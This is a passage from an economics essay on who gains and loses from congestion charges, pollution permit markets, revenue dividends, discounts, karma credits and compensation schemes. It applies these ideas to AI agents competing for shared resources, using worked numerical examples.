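Cook and colleagues found no significant difference in how much traffic sped up in richer and poorer neighbourhoods. If anything, the gains were greatest in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, where median household income averages about $44,500. But the people driving through a poor neighbourhood don't necessarily live there, so this is only a rough guide to who benefits.

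Some groups probably did lose. *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing* (Ren, Ji and Chow, 2025) models how much harder the toll makes it for people to reach their destinations. It estimates the loss at about $240 million a year, concentrated in Upper Manhattan, Brooklyn and Hudson County, New Jersey. The loss fell most heavily on people who could not easily switch to public transport or go somewhere else.

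The toll raises enough money to make up for these losses. In the model, cutting the average wait for public transport by about half a minute would offset the total loss to New York City residents, as would $136 million a year in cheaper fares. Offsetting the loss to New Jersey residents would take about $109 million in cheaper fares. Making sure that every group and county gained would require much more, both a cut of one to two minutes in waiting times and $100 million to $300 million a year.

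People who never drive can lose too. Inside Climate News' *New York's Congestion Pricing Could Worsen Traffic in Poor Neighborhoods* reported fears that drivers avoiding the toll would add traffic in the South Bronx. A later study found worse air near some highways there. Cheaper public transport does little for people who live beside those roads.

The richest 40% of earners in London paid 60% of the congestion charge, according to *Congestion pricing impacts people differently depending on their income* (Westling, 2023), which summarises a study by MIT researchers. They therefore paid more per person than everyone else. But they may also receive around 60% of all income, in which case the charge took about the same share of their income as of everyone else's. People who disagree about whether a charge is fair are often using different measures, either the amount paid per person or the share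 of income paid.

The effects of congestion charges also vary between cities, because the people who drive at busy times are mostly rich in some cities but not in others. *Evaluating congestion pricing schemes using agent-based passenger and freight microsimulation* (2023) cites studies that find such charges regressive, meaning harder on the poor, and others that find the reverse. It concludes that theory cannot determine whether a charge will be regressive.

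### Did California's permit markets move pollution to the poor?

Another worry about permit markets is that companies may buy permits and keep polluting where poor people live. California's carbon market has faced this criticism since it began in 2013. The carbon dioxide from burning fuel doesn't harm a factory's neighbours directly, but the soot and nitrogen oxides released with it do.

In 2018, Lara Cushing and her colleagues compared emissions from regulated sites before and after trading began. Just over half of the sites had increased their average yearly greenhouse gas emissions within the state. Neighbourhoods where emissions rose had more poor residents and more people of colour than those where emissions fell.

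Danae Hernandez-Cortes and Kyle Meng reached a more favourable conclusion in 2023. They estimated what would have happened without the market, partly by comparing regulated sites with unregulated ones, and modelled where the wind carried the pollution. They found that the market narrowed the pollution gap between disadvantaged communities and others, after the gap had been widening before 2013.

The two studies answer different questions. A before-and-after comparison shows what happened to a plant's neighbours, while estimating the market's effect requires a comparison group. California's economy was still recovering from a recession, so emissions could rise even if the market was holding them down. Suppose a plant released 100 tons of soot before the market and 105 tons after it, but would have released 115 tons without it. Its neighbours breathe dirtier air than before, even though the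 market kept emissions 10 tons lower than they would have been. Looking only at areas near a plant can also miss effects on people farther downwind.

An older emissions market in the Los Angeles area, which has limited nitrogen oxides since 1994, seems to have been neutral across income and ethnic groups. Meredith Fowlie, Stephen Holland and Erin Mansur matched its factories and power stations with similar ones elsewhere in California that faced conventional rules. They reported in 2012 that emissions had fallen about 20% more on average under the market, and that the change did not vary significantly with the neighbourhood's income or ethnicity.

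The gap between poor and rich neighbourhoods can still narrow. If poor neighbourhoods start with 100 tons of pollution and rich ones with 50, a 20% cut in both reduces the difference from 50 tons to 40. But the cuts may not be equal, as the sulphur dioxide market showed. If holders could use permits for agents' requests on any site, congestion could likewise move to the sites that poorer people depend on.

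### Sharing the money equally

Suppose 100 people use a service each month, and each use costs other people $4. After the authority introduces a charge of $4 per use, 20 heavy users use it five times each and 80 light users once each. The 180 uses raise $720, and the authority pays each person a dividend of $7.20.

| | Charge paid | Dividend | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heavy user** | $20.00 | $7.20 | −$12.80 |
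| **Light user** | $4.00 | $7.20 | +$3.20 |

The dividend barely weakens the incentive to limit use, because one more use still costs the user $4 and adds only 4 cents to their own dividend.

The table leaves out the benefit of fewer uses. Suppose the charge cuts each heavy user from eight uses to five. The 60 uses they give up had cost other people $240, or $2.40 for each of the 100 users if everyone shares the harm equally. If each of those uses was worth $2 to the heavy user, giving up three costs that user another $6. Overall, a light user then gains $5.60 and a heavy user loses $16.40. The group gains $120 in total, but the heavy users, who make up a fifth of it, are worse off.

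If heavy users are mostly rich, the dividend reduces inequality. Suppose 50 of the 100 users are poor, and 5 of those 50 are heavy users. Counting only charges and dividends, the poor gain $80 as a group and the rich lose $80. But each of the five poor heavy users loses $12.80, the same amount as a rich heavy user. That is ten times as large a share of a $2,000 monthly income as of a $20,000 one.

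Heavy users may have good reasons for their use. With a fee per job application, for example, someone who has just lost a job might pay for 50 applications in a month while someone with a job pays for one. The economist James Sallee argues that efficient policies leave some people worse off in this way, which may help explain why such policies so often fail politically. *Market Design for Tradable Mobility Credits* (2021) finds the same problem in simulated road schemes. Tolls were regressive when the revenue was not returned, and even an equal share of tradable credits did not guarantee that everyone would gain.

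Giving the whole $720 to the 50 poor users would raise their dividend to $14.40. The poor light users would then gain $10.40 each, but the poor heavy users would still lose $5.60. An equal payment large enough to fully protect a group's heaviest users would overcompensate everyone else in the group.

### Discounts, free allowances and rising charges

A discount on each use reaches poor people who are heavy users. In May 2023, Streetsblog NYC's *MTA Will Offer Congestion Pricing Discounts For Low-Income 'Frequent Drivers'* reported plans to give drivers with household incomes under $50,000 a 25% discount after their first ten trips each month. The MTA had doubled this to 50% by the time the congestion toll began. A qualifying driver who enters the zone at peak times on 20 days a month therefore pays $135 instead of $180, while one who drives in eight times a month gets no discount.

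Discounts also encourage uses that do more harm than good. Suppose an action does $4 of harm to others, but poor users pay only $2 for it. A poor user who values the action at $3 may take it and gain $1, while everyone else loses $2 after receiving the payment. Giving that user $1 in cash would have cost everyone else half as much.

Discounts can also reach people who don't need them. A ticket reseller could pay poorer people to let it run agents through their accounts, saving $2 a use. And a website would have to find out its users' incomes, which many people would not want to reveal.

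Ahlvik, Liski and Mäkimattila (2023) find in *Pigouvian Income Taxation* that the best charge for harm may rise or fall with income, and that the income tax adjusts in the opposite direction so that richer people still pay more overall.

A free basic allowance can be set without information about income, and it suits services that everybody needs. But it removes the price for the uses it covers. If everyone in the $4 example gets two free uses a month, each light user may take a second one for a benefit of only $1. The 80 extra uses would produce $80 of benefit and $320 of harm. Paying people for the free uses they don't take would restore the incentive to limit use, but the allowance would then be equivalent to a dividend.

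The authority could instead charge more for uses after the first, for example $2 for the first and $6 for each one after that. Light users, with one use, would pay $2, and heavy users, with five, would pay $26. This resembles the best policy in Doligalski and colleagues' model, where only people with earnings could reach high levels of use. It is a poor policy if some heavy users are looking for work. It also puts the wrong price on nearly every use, since each does $4 of harm. A user could also spread five uses over five accounts and pay only $10.

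Competition also limits rising charges. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) studies a government that controls only part of a market, because consumers can always buy from private sellers instead. Similarly, a website whose users can switch to rival sites cannot charge its heavy users much more than those sites do, so it may not raise enough to subsidise its other users.

### Equal budgets for every agent

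Another option is to replace ordinary money with a special agent currency. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user an equal amount, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority slots. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island's resources in an auction where everyone starts with the same number of clamshells.

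The aim is to pass Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose two users each have 100 credits. One spends 90 on a priority slot for a ticket sale, and the other spends 90 on four overnight computing jobs. Neither has reason to envy the other, because each could have bid for what the other bought.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that a more capable agent may bid more skilfully and make better use of what it wins, so equal budgets would not produce equal results. People without agents, or who don't want one to bid for them, would also need a different arrangement.

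The authority would have to decide whether to let users sell their credits for money. If it does, both sides gain from each sale, but the credits will tend to move to richer users. Weitzman pointed out that people who sell their ration tickets are better off, but the good may not reach those who need it most. If the authority bans sales, a poor user who needs cash more than fast bookings gets little from the scheme.

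An auction also accounts only for the interests of bidders. Its price reflects what other users would pay for the same slot, but not the noise on a side street or the danger to a cyclist.

### Karma credits

Ezzat Elokda and his colleagues at ETH Zurich have developed a system of credits called karma, which people can earn and spend but not buy. Someone who wants priority today bids karma for it. The karma that winners spend goes back to the users, so a person who lets others go first has karma to bid for priority later.

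Suppose two commuters compete for one fast slot each day. Waiting costs each of them $1 on an ordinary day and $10 on an urgent one, and one day in five is urgent. If they toss a coin for it, each loses an average of $1.40 a day. If the more urgent trip always wins, the average loss falls to 68 cents.

Money would sort the trips less well if one commuter were much richer. Suppose the rich commuter would pay $5 to avoid waiting on an ordinary day and $50 on an urgent day, while the poor commuter would pay $1 and $10. The poor commuter then gets the slot only when their trip is urgent and the rich commuter's is not, which happens on 16% of days. With karma, each would get it about half the time.

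Elokda and colleagues modelled a morning commute in which drivers bid karma for a fast lane. Access did not depend on income, and drivers of every kind did better on average over time than with no scheme. When the karma was shared equally, the scheme reduced congestion as much as the best money toll. In a separate online experiment, people with no training also did better with karma than with random allocation. The gains were largest when urgent needs were rare but serious, and when participants simply chose between two bids.

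Agents may suit karma well, because they can keep track of a user's credits and judge when to spend them. But the scheme only works if people return often enough to take turns. A person who appeals to a tribunal once has no chance to build up credit, and someone whose every trip is urgent will soon run out. Agents may exaggerate how urgent a task is, though wasting karma this way leaves their user with less for later. Karma also raises no money for bystanders.

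### Paying the people who are harmed

People have less reason to avoid harm if their compensation rises with it. This is a drawback of giving the revenue from a charge to those who suffer the harm, though doing so may seem fairest.

Suppose traffic noise costs a resident $10 a month. Better windows would cost $4 a month and reduce the harm to $3. Without compensation, the resident fits the windows, and the total cost is $7. If drivers must compensate the resident for whatever harm remains, the resident is better off keeping the old windows, and the total cost is $10. More people might also move to the street, since the payments would make up for the noise.

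The same thing can happen in negotiations. In the $40 deal, a counterparty who receives $10 whenever the other side uses a hard agent can expect $19 whether that side's agent is hard or gentle, and so no longer has a reason to look for a gentler trading partner. On a busy website, paying users for every delayed request would encourage them to send requests at the worst times, which their agents could do automatically.

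A fixed payment avoids these problems. If everyone who lived on the street when the scheme began received $10 a month regardless of what they did about the noise, the resident would fit the windows and be $3 better off than if there had been no noise. Later arrivals would get nothing, but they would probably have paid less for their homes because of the noise.

Fixed payments are harder to arrange for people harmed by agents. A street has a list of addresses, but nobody has a list of the people who waited behind an assertive car or missed a restaurant table because a faster agent booked it after a cancellation. An equal dividend for everyone may be the closest practical substitute, although it would pay some people who were never harmed and pay too little to those harmed most often.
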